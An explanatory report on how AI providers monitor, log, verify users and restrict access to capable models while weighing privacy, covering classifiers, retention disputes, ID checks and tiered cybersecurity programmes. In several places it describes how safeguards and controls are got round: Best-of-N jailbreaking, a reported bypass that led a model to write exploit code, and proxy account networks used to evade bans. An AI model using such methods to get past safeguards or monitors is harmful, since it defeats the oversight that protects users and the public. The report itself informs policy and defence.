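# Monitoring and logging the use of general-purpose AI under privacy constraints

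## What do AI providers monitor, and why does this conflict with privacy?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks on a computer. Providers, the companies that run these models and offer them to others, monitor how people use them. They check what users ask and what the model returns, store part of it, and act when they find fraud, malware, work on weapons or sexual material involving children. People also use these models to discuss their illnesses, marriages, lawsuits and unreleased products, so providers cannot search for misuse without also handling private information.

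Automated systems do nearly all of the monitoring, and people see only a small fraction of what is monitored, because the volume is so large. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, has 1.2 billion weekly users. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University digest of a study from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, gives about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users. Reading one message in a thousand would have meant reading 2.5 million a day. Other companies also build software on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI reported in 2026 that this channel handled more than 15 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute, or over 21 trillion a day.

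### The path of a request

When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the app encrypts the text and sends it over the internet with a code that identifies the account. This encryption, TLS, also protects online banking, and it hides the text from the wifi and phone networks that carry it. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a comparison of eight ways to keep sensitive details out of prompts, points out that TLS does not hide the text from the provider. The provider or a contractor decrypts the request on arrival; OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare for this on its US and EU addresses. The provider's machines then ordinarily work with readable text, because the model computes its answer from the words.

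Before a prompt reaches the model, an automated system called a safety classifier can estimate how likely the text is to belong to a prohibited use. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, and another classifier can score its answer as it is generated. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's models, describes separate input and output classifiers as standard for the most capable ("frontier") models, because refusal training alone does not yet stop every attempt at misuse.

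A high score can produce a flag, a signal that an interaction or account may need action or review. Some actions take seconds. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs additional checks, and if the answer fails them, the user receives nothing. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder measure, adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text the model receives before the user's words, to steer the reply away from spam or malware. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the reply.

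After sending the answer back to the phone, the provider either stores or discards the exchange, which may exist in several copies. One is the chat history that the user sees, and deleting a chat there removes only that copy. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes two more. Application state is data that a feature needs to work, such as an uploaded file or a conversation to resume later, and abuse monitoring logs help the company enforce its rules. A cache of encrypted intermediate calculations can also remain for up to 24 hours on the machines that ran the model. If the model calls on an outside service during the task, that service also receives data and applies its own rules.

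Providers' policies share several terms. Content means the words, images and files that a user sends, and the model's reply. Metadata means data about the exchange, such as the account, the time, the network address and the volume of use. A log is a stored record of an interaction and may combine content with metadata. The retention period is how long the provider keeps a log before deleting it. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default.

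Content and metadata are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. OpenAI counts a classifier's output as metadata derived from content, but a score that marks a conversation as probably about nerve agents reveals a lot about that conversation, even after the provider has deleted the text.

### Three purposes and the data they need

Providers monitor to stop harmful answers immediately, to investigate accounts afterwards, and to learn how people use a model in general. These purposes require very different data.

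A provider can check and stop an answer using only the current exchange, without knowing the user's name or keeping a copy after the check. Such checks therefore work even under zero data retention (ZDR), a contractual promise not to store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, with stated exceptions. For customers with ZDR, OpenAI adds checks that look for suspicious cybersecurity work in individual requests, and it can stop an answer midway.

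Monitoring each exchange separately has limits because a single exchange often does not show the user's purpose. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which describes work at Anthropic, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The request would look the same whether the user was testing the site or running a click farm to cheat advertisers.

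Investigating an account requires more data, because someone has to examine many requests together. The provider needs stored content, the time of each request and a stable identifier that links them. The method of Sumers and colleagues shows why scores alone are not enough. Software condenses each interaction into a short summary, then summarises hundreds of those summaries into a report on one user. A human reviewer who finds the report worrying then reads the original prompts it cites. Anthropic recognises that a summary of a private conversation is still private, and applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the originals.

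Providers can learn about general use from a sample of conversations without knowing whose they are. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) presented a tool that groups conversations by topic and shows analysts only the groups. In a million conversations, it classified over 10% as web and mobile app development and over 7% as education. OpenAI sampled 0.1% of users whose accounts were created between October 2025 and May 2026, and found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Software still has to process the content to sort it by topic, and measuring how the same people's use changes over six months requires linking their messages over that time, though not knowing their names.

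In practice, these purposes overlap. In September 2024 Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam meant to manipulate search engines. Although no single conversation broke the rules, the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed them. A tool for studying groups had led to an investigation of particular accounts. Anthropic restricted this use to staff with a legitimate safety need and did not let Clio's results trigger automatic penalties. These rules limit how the data is used, but the underlying data would still support both studying groups and investigating particular accounts.

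### Who can see what

How much a provider sees also depends on how the user reaches the model.

Users of consumer apps deal directly with the provider, which holds both their account and their conversations. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* found that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all allow human review of some conversations, for safety or to improve the product. Opting out of having chats used for training does not stop safety review, and Microsoft tells users of its Copilot assistant that they cannot opt out of human review completely. Paying for a personal subscription doesn't help much, because it adds features but the consumer privacy terms still apply.

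Other companies' software sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), which puts a developer between the user and the provider. The developer knows its own users and can keep its own logs. The provider receives the text but may know only the developer's account. If one customer of a homework app is abusive, the provider may be able to trace the requests to the app but not to the customer.

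To tell such people apart, OpenAI recommends but does not require that developers attach a stable identifier for each end user, made by hashing an email address or internal user ID into a code that does not show the original. Anthropic also leaves the choice to the developer. The identifier lets the provider link one person's requests and block that person without learning who they are. If the developer does not supply one, the whole organisation may lose access. The block lasts only as long as the developer keeps the same person from opening a new account.

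With enterprise plans, the employer, not the employee who types the prompt, signs the contract and chooses the settings. These contracts usually restrict training on the data, but their limits on storage vary, even between one provider's products. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* notes that the chat product in Claude Enterprise runs with standard retention, whereas organisations can use the programming tool Claude Code under zero data retention (ZDR) with most models.

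Cloud platforms add another party, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell other companies' models from their own data centres. *Data retention*, documentation from Amazon's cloud division AWS as of June 2026, describes three possibilities for its Bedrock service. Depending on the customer's setting and the model's requirements, nobody stores the exchange, AWS may store it without sharing it with the model's developer, or AWS may also share it with the developer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 required sharing, and AWS stated that prompts and answers went to Anthropic. Anthropic, however, writes that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. Both statements could be true if Anthropic examines the data inside Amazon's systems, but a customer who reads both cannot be sure who has the copy.

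Providers also stage access by risk. Restricted access limits a model to approved people or organisations, while general release opens it to anyone who accepts the terms and, where required, pays. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists an example of each from November 2026, with Claude Mythos 5.2 available to approved partners and Claude Fable 5.2 available to everyone. The earlier pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, shared one underlying model, but Fable had additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic uses "Covered Model" for a model capable enough to need special retention and access rules, which apply on every platform that sells it.

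### Why the records cause a dispute

The case for keeping records is that some misuse is visible only across many requests. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, one of Anthropic's examples, an attacker rewords a forbidden request hundreds of times until some version gets past the safeguards. Espionage and data extortion can also consist of steps that look harmless individually. For these reasons, Anthropic began requiring 30-day data retention for its Covered Models in June 2026, including for business customers who had zero data retention for everything else.

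It is harder to say how much misuse this monitoring catches, because the evidence comes from the providers and much of it consists of examples. Sumers and colleagues reported that, apart from testers' activity, the most serious misuse their monitoring of computer use had found by early 2025 was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. The 2026 argument for monitoring is based less on misuse already caught than on what more capable models would let an attacker do. That seems a reasonable basis for caution, but it makes the benefit of any particular log hard to measure, and the log reduces privacy as soon as it exists.

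This loss of privacy mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong, because a provider that wants to examine a pattern across past conversations has to keep them before it knows which ones belong to the pattern. Removing names protects people only partly. Tom's Guide notes that a chat about a diagnosis or a dispute at work can contain personal information with no name attached.

Stored conversations get out in several ways, and Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a paper on privacy risks in language models, collected cases:

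- Public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and over 225,000 OpenAI login credentials turned up on criminal markets. Neither case, as described, involved a monitoring log, but an intruder with a stolen login can read only the chats that somebody has stored.
- In May 2025 a US federal court, in a lawsuit brought by the New York Times, ordered OpenAI to preserve consumer and API data, including chats that users had deleted. Most of those users had no part in the case. Customers with ZDR agreements were exempt.
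- In September 2025 Anthropic began to use consumer conversations for training unless the user opted out, and extended retention for those who did not opt out from 30 days to five years.

Businesses have a further objection, since many owe confidentiality to patients, clients or account holders. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) agrees with Anthropic that serious risks may appear only across multiple interactions, but argues that compulsory data retention conflicts with many customers' duties. It proposes automated review of related requests, with the content kept in storage the customer controls or encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presents the two companies as opposed.

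The two sides moved closer within weeks. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic had heard from more than 100 enterprise customers, and that many of them, especially in regulated industries, found retention difficult to accept. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group spent months working on the terms with Anthropic. The members wanted to settle who holds the data and the keys, how far automated review extends, and when a human may look at the data.

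In late November Anthropic still kept prompts and answers from Covered Models for at least 30 days by default, so the word "drops" in CX Today's headline overstates the change. Anthropic also offered eligible customers ZDR with the Fable models temporarily, until they could move to the new arrangement. Customer-controlled storage still keeps a record of the conversations, and the dispute is now largely over whose storage holds them and who can open them.

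### Models that no provider can watch

The discussion so far has covered models that run on computers controlled by a provider or its cloud partner. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model locally. The developer doesn't receive these users' requests, so it can't score them, log them or hand them to a court.

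This is routine. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), researchers ran Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 locally, but had to go through an API for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They also tested Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, models built to detect harmful text. A person who runs a downloaded model can put such a guard in front of it, or leave it out. (A company that hosts a downloadable model for paying customers is a provider like any other and can keep logs.)

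Providers cannot monitor models that people download and run on their own machines, so monitoring can hinder only misusers who need something these models cannot yet do, or who do not bother to switch. Running a model locally also appeals to legitimate users such as hospitals and law firms, because they can keep their prompts on their own machines and need not rely on anyone's promise to delete them.

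## How can a provider find out who is using its model?

A provider that runs a model on its own machines can usually tie a request to an account. It can check which person or company is behind the account in several ways, from confirming an email address to asking for a passport and a selfie. The stronger checks take more effort from the user and create more sensitive data, and OpenAI and Anthropic ask only some of their users to complete them.

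### Contact details, cards and devices

An email check proves only that someone can read mail sent to a particular address. It takes the user a minute, and anyone who fails it or gets banned can create another free address. A code sent by text message proves control of a phone number. Phone numbers cost a little more to obtain in bulk, although some services rent them out just for receiving these codes. A working payment card is better evidence, since a bank has normally identified its owner. But the provider learns only that the card works, and a stolen card can work too. People without a card also can't use anything that requires one.

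OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the account information the company collects: name, contact details, login credentials, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. The name and date of birth are whatever the user typed at sign-up, so these records are more useful for linking accounts than for identifying people. For example, fifty accounts that pay with the same card probably have one operator, even if each is under a different name.

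Providers can collect device and network signals without any effort from the user, who mostly doesn't notice. A request arrives with a network address, the browser type and settings, and the time. OpenAI also collects device identifiers, the operating system and the time zone, and it estimates the user's general area from the network address, partly to spot unusual logins. The record grows with every visit. These signals are good at showing that today's user resembles yesterday's, but poor at showing who that user is, because a virtual private network replaces the user's address with its own, a whole university may share one address, and a new phone can look like a new person.

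### Guessing a user's age

Providers can use similar signals to estimate a user's age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists three signals: the general topics people talk about, the times of day they use the service and how long the account has existed. OpenAI also uses the age the person stated, and acknowledges that its estimate is sometimes wrong. An adult misclassified as a teenager keeps the account and sees no adverts, but loses access to some features and material, such as romantic roleplay. The method also creates personal data that the user never supplied, based partly on their conversations.

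An adult who wants the restrictions lifted can give Persona, an identity-checking company, a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and sends OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops running predictions on the account, so users can end the analysis of their habits, but only by showing their face or ID to another company. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, the check is compulsory in Italy, where users who miss the deadline can have their accounts deactivated.

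Anthropic admits only adults to its consumer product, so a wrong guess about age has worse consequences there. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the company disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor and lets the holder appeal through Yoti, another checking company. The holder can take a selfie for an age estimate, photograph an ID, or share an "over 18" statement from Yoti's app. Yoti deletes the images as soon as it has checked the age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. An adult may lose the account for a while, but Anthropic receives less data than OpenAI, which gets the date of birth.

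### Verifying an organisation

Businesses face a different check. In April 2025 OpenAI began unlocking advanced models for developers who verified their organisation with a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The process has since grown, and OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a business check, an identity check, or both, before a customer can use certain products, features or models. For the business check, a company gives its legal name and address and, if asked, a tax or registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for it. OpenAI may compare these with public registers and screen the company for risk. It also asks for accurate information about how the company uses or plans to use the models.

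A successful business check proves that a company is legally registered and that someone plausibly represents it. Much of the data is already public, so the main loss of privacy is for the employee who has to show an ID. One person can verify only one account or organisation, which prevents a single passport from being used to open hundreds of accounts, but people can still register a shell company and pass the check.

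Honest customers can also fail verification. OpenAI writes that nobody can manually override a result and that it will not explain a particular decision, although a rejected customer keeps the access it already had. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *[Help] "Organization could not be verified"*, one user reported being locked out after two attempts with a valid ID that had a slightly old photo. Another got through by inviting an alternative account into the organisation and verifying with that account. The workaround was presumably innocent, but it shows that the verified person can be only loosely connected to the organisation's use of the model.

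OpenAI's help page for these checks gives no deletion date for the ID images and doesn't name the company that holds them. The seven-day limit applies to age checks. OpenAI's privacy policy lets it keep personal data for as long as it needs to provide its services or for purposes such as security and legal compliance.

### A document and a face

The strongest routine method is to check an identity document against a selfie. The user photographs the original document and then their own face, and software compares the two and looks for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. A pass is good evidence that someone who resembles the photo was holding a document that looked genuine. It doesn't establish what that person intends to do or prevent them from handing the account to someone else afterwards.

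Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may face an identity check when they access certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. In Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*, a company spokesperson gives a narrower description, limiting the checks to a small number of cases in which activity looks fraudulent or abusive. Anthropic's June 2026 privacy policy update differs again. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), the new wording applied to accounts that Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave their holders a way to appeal. A user who reads all three descriptions can't easily predict whether they will have to show ID. OpenAI is no more specific about its ordinary users. Its *Why am I being asked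 to verify my identity?* says that it occasionally asks for a government ID and makes no exceptions.

Persona runs the check for Anthropic and stores the images on its own systems. Anthropic can view a record through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but says it does not copy or store the images. Anthropic is the data controller, meaning it decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona keeps them. The July 2026 changes apply only to consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the data covered by the changes include the image of the document, the ID number, the date of birth, a photo or video of the face, and a facial geometry template, which is a set of measurements that software uses to recognise a face.

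It is unclear how long this material is kept. Persona refers users to the policy of the organisation that requested the check, and Anthropic's help page gives no retention period. The State of AI, a news site, reports that Anthropic's spokesperson did not say when the material is deleted, whereas the games platform Roblox, another Persona customer, says that images are deleted immediately after processing. The retention period matters because people cannot change their faces after a leak as they would a password.

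Persona's record has made users more nervous. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that in February 2026 researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files open to anyone on a server authorised for US government use. The files contained program code. According to Malwarebytes' *[updated] Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), Persona replied that they came from an isolated test environment and exposed no personal data. The researchers also alleged, according to Dataconomy, that the code set a three-year retention period for some face data and permanent storage for government IDs, while companies were promising one year. Persona answered that its customers control deletion. Both could be right, since software can offer a setting that no customer uses, but only an inspection of the live system would settle the question.

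The chat platform Discord had by then adopted a stricter rule for its own age checks, requiring facial age estimation to run entirely on the user's device. Discord said Persona did not meet this requirement. The digital rights group EFF (2026), which reported this, objects more generally to making people hand over sensitive information to use basic online services. Document checks also exclude some people, such as those whose only proof of identity is a temporary paper licence. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse digital driver's licences, and OpenAI accepts documents only from the countries it supports.

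### Why a verified account is not a known user

Even a perfect identity check identifies only the person who passed it, and someone else may be using the account. Someone who steals a login gets the access that the owner's checks allowed. Families and small offices share accounts. A reseller may buy access in its own name and sell it to people unknown to the provider. A cloud platform may know more about the customer than the model's developer does, but it only knows which company the customer is and can't tell which employee is using the model.

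The largest public example combines several of these. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude, and Anthropic does not sell access in China.

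The laboratories used commercial proxy services, which resell access to American models. These services spread their traffic over large networks of accounts, some on Anthropic's API and some on cloud platforms, and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Across the whole case, accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, no more than a keen programmer might produce. But Moonshot's accounts must have averaged thousands each, since it made 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic counts as hundreds of accounts.

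Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. The accounts in DeepSeek's campaign had shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. Many prompts were harmless on their own, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, but variations of them arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic used network addresses and request metadata to identify who was responsible, and in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

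The account comes from Anthropic, a competitor of the three laboratories, and TechInformed noted that none of them had responded publicly when it published its report. If the account is accurate, weak signals in metadata led Anthropic to specific DeepSeek researchers whom no sign-up check had identified and who had presumably taken some care to hide. The same method could help investigators find fraud, but it should concern users who assume that metadata without a name is anonymous.

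Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters exploited most. Requiring an identity document for every account would have made it much more expensive to obtain 20,000 of them, since the operator would have needed thousands of willing or deceived people. But every ordinary customer would also have had to show a document, and a reseller with enough verified accounts could still have passed along its customers' requests.

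### The directive of 12 June 2026

Four months later, the US government required Anthropic to know which of its users were foreign nationals, which none of these methods was built to establish. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, the company received an order from the Commerce Department about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

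Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did so because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted because he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A report from Amazon prompted him to act. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could do the same. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

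The legal basis was also new. Lutnick's letter required a licence for any export or transfer of the models and counted remote access through an API as an export, according to Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014. Members of Congress from both parties asked for the legal authority and the technical evidence (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued. S&P Global (2026) later reported a senior Commerce official's testimony that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

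Lutnick lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of trusted partners for Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) noted in Tech Policy Press that the exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

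Anthropic's account of the settlement contains no nationality check, so the problem that led to the models being shut down for everyone remained. A user's location is easy to estimate but doesn't establish nationality, since a French engineer in Ohio is a foreign national and an American student in Berlin is not. A payment card shows at best where a bank issued it. Identity documents help only sometimes, because a passport states a nationality but a driver's licence, which Anthropic also accepts, generally doesn't. Nationality is even harder to check under business contracts. Anthropic has announced a partnership under which the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and verifying the company would not establish any employee's nationality.

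The exemption of 26 June avoided this problem by approving organisations and accepting the foreigners who worked for them. A government that wants to restrict a widely used model at short notice will probably have to do something similar or accept a shutdown for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to assess users' nationality. For a consumer service, such controls would mean collecting passports from millions of people in case an order comes.

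### Checking the customers of data centres

An older proposal would instead put the check at the companies that rent out computing power. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that the United States should give these companies a version of the know-your-customer (KYC) duty that banks have. The duty would apply above a threshold of computing power, set high enough to cover only the development of the most advanced models. Cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. They could also cut a customer off at any time, which a chip maker can't do after selling a chip.

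President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for US cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would also require them to verify foreign customers' identities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Mayer Brown, a rule of that month extended export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. In June 2026 a bill to give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access was still before Congress, even though the department had just used such a power against Anthropic.

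The proposal would add little expense, because a company that rents thousands of chips already has lawyers and accounts. Few people would lose anonymity as long as the threshold stays high, but a threshold low enough to cover an ordinary rented server would mean collecting documents from students and journalists. Most of the customers excluded would be legitimate foreign firms that are suspect because of their home country or whose ownership is hard to document. A determined customer could evade the check by splitting its work among several cloud companies or renting through a front.

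The larger limitation is that these checks identify whoever trains or hosts a model, not whoever sends it prompts. They would have helped little in the copying case, because the laboratories were collecting Claude's answers and not renting Anthropic's chips.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

Providers often need a single fact about a user, such as whether they are over 18, but a passport reveals far more. With a digital credential, a trusted body checks the user's documents once and puts a digitally signed statement of that fact on their phone. A website can then verify the signature and learn only that fact. Yoti's "over 18" statement works broadly in this way for Claude, although Yoti still has to be trustworthy.

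A signature alone does not guarantee privacy, because two websites that receive the same signed statement can compare records and recognise the same person. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, address this by letting a phone prove that it holds a valid statement without showing it.

Proving that someone is a unique person is harder, since the issuer must make sure that nobody enrols twice. In a 2024 paper, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed that an issuer give each person at most one "personhood credential". The holder's device would derive a different pseudonym for each service. A provider could then tell when two accounts belonged to the same person and refuse to let someone return after a ban. It would not learn the person's name, and even with the issuer's help it could not match the pseudonym to those the person used elsewhere.

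Such credentials would cost each website little to check, but setting them up would be expensive because somebody has to enrol people, replace lost phones and catch duplicates. People without documents would still be left out unless the issuer accepted other evidence, and anyone without a suitable phone would need an alternative. The software also has to withstand attack. Soon after the European Union released an age verification app, Biometric Update reported claims that its biometrics could be bypassed and said a new version was on its way. A legitimate holder can also lend a credential to someone else, just as they can lend a verified account.

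A credential could in principle also show citizenship. Americans could then have kept using Fable 5 in June without giving Anthropic their names, but only if millions of them had already held such a credential when the order arrived.

A one-per-person credential looks well suited to countering proxy networks, because an operator would have to recruit a real person for each of its 20,000 accounts and another after every ban. It would help much less against a single user planning a serious crime, because the provider could ban the pseudonym but would have no name to give the police.

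## What oversight is possible while access is restricted?

A provider that can't identify most of its users can begin by giving access only to a few it has chosen. Organisations apply or receive an invitation, and the provider finds out who they are and what they want the model for before they send a prompt. It can also ask them questions later.

### From GPT-3 to structured access

OpenAI's release of GPT-3, a large language model, was an early example of oversight through restricted access. OpenAI kept the model's weights on its own machines and in June 2020 opened an API as a private beta with a waiting list. Developers explained what they wanted to build, and OpenAI reviewed their products before launch. In March 2021 it reported just over 300 applications built on GPT-3, few enough for staff to look at each one. That November it dropped the waiting list in the countries it supported,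 citing progress on safeguards.

In *Structured Access* (2022), AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane proposed letting people use a model through an interface its developer controls. Others can then benefit from the model without the developer publishing its weights, which can't be taken back once released. The developer can also restrict what people do with the model and stop them from copying it or retraining it to remove its safeguards. Public chatbots and programmes for a few vetted experts are both forms of structured access.

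### The programmes of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely. The launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

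On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an attack on any partner's code could do serious damage. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

OpenAI gave more people access from the start. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, and in April it added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which gave access to roughly 40 organisations.

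Anthropic has since moved towards applications too. Its Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October, and Glasswing members are moving into the highest. The tiers differ mainly in how close the work they allow comes to a real attack. In the table below, penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

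| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 people | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
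| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Finding flaws, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Applicants with separate approval | Advanced defensive work and offensive testing, with a model trained for it |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using a publicly known software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write code that exploits the flaw and suggests safer checks. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable program to test it on, but it won't attack a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is for specialists with stronger verification, will attack a live server. A request to attack a server can look identical whether or not the owner has agreed, so OpenAI has to rely on what it knows about the customer.

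### From application to removal

An owner or administrator applies to Anthropic's programme once for the whole organisation. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company wants the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, the previously described document check on the applicant, and an account of the team's security work.

For offensive work, Anthropic also wants proof that the team does what it says. A company with its own testers can submit a security certificate or the cybersecurity section of its annual report. The company names the team and its lead, gives the approximate headcount, and supplies professional certificates, public research or a redacted test report. It confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.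 It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian edition of its application form for businesses, includes contract terms in English under which the customer promises that its answers are true and must report any material change. The customer may use the model only for legitimate, defensive and authorised work, and must tell OpenAI at once if it suspects that someone has misused its access. If a breach of these terms harms a third party, the customer covers OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply.

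Other conditions protect against stolen access. Anthropic requires offensive teams to use phishing-resistant logins and company-controlled devices, and to run background checks on staff. OpenAI also requires phishing-resistant logins for its most permissive models. Neither company lets a participant pass its access on to clients without further approval. Anthropic can approve a service in which the participant's staff operate Claude and the client receives only a finished report. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI has begun letting partner companies build its models into products for their clients.

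Once work begins, Anthropic stores participants' prompts and the answers they receive, and by default people may review what its automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from retention for Anthropic's most capable models can keep that exemption. At OpenAI, approval does not include zero data retention, which OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes as a separate arrangement.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund. Removal is harder to evade than an ordinary ban because the person behind the company needs a new organisation that can pass the same checks. For example, a small testing firm without an established accreditation must show Anthropic a business registration at least a year old.

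Participants give up a good deal of privacy in this process. Employees undergo background checks, and their employer may have to describe its defences to an outside company. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government, which presumably sees at least part of what applicants submit. The stored conversations may be even more sensitive. A bank that uses Claude to attack its own payment system creates a record of weaknesses it has not yet fixed, which an intruder could use to plan an attack.

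### A few hundred organisations and a billion accounts

When a provider knows which organisation is using its model, it can investigate a flag by asking the organisation about it. Suppose a classifier flags a request for code to break into a payment server. If a vetted testing firm sent it, a reviewer can look up the firm's tier and ask its contact who authorised the test. OpenAI's form requires applicants to be willing to answer further questions before and after approval. The firm could still lie, but it has signed a contract and would risk its access and reputation, whereas someone with a free account would risk nothing by inventing an authorisation.

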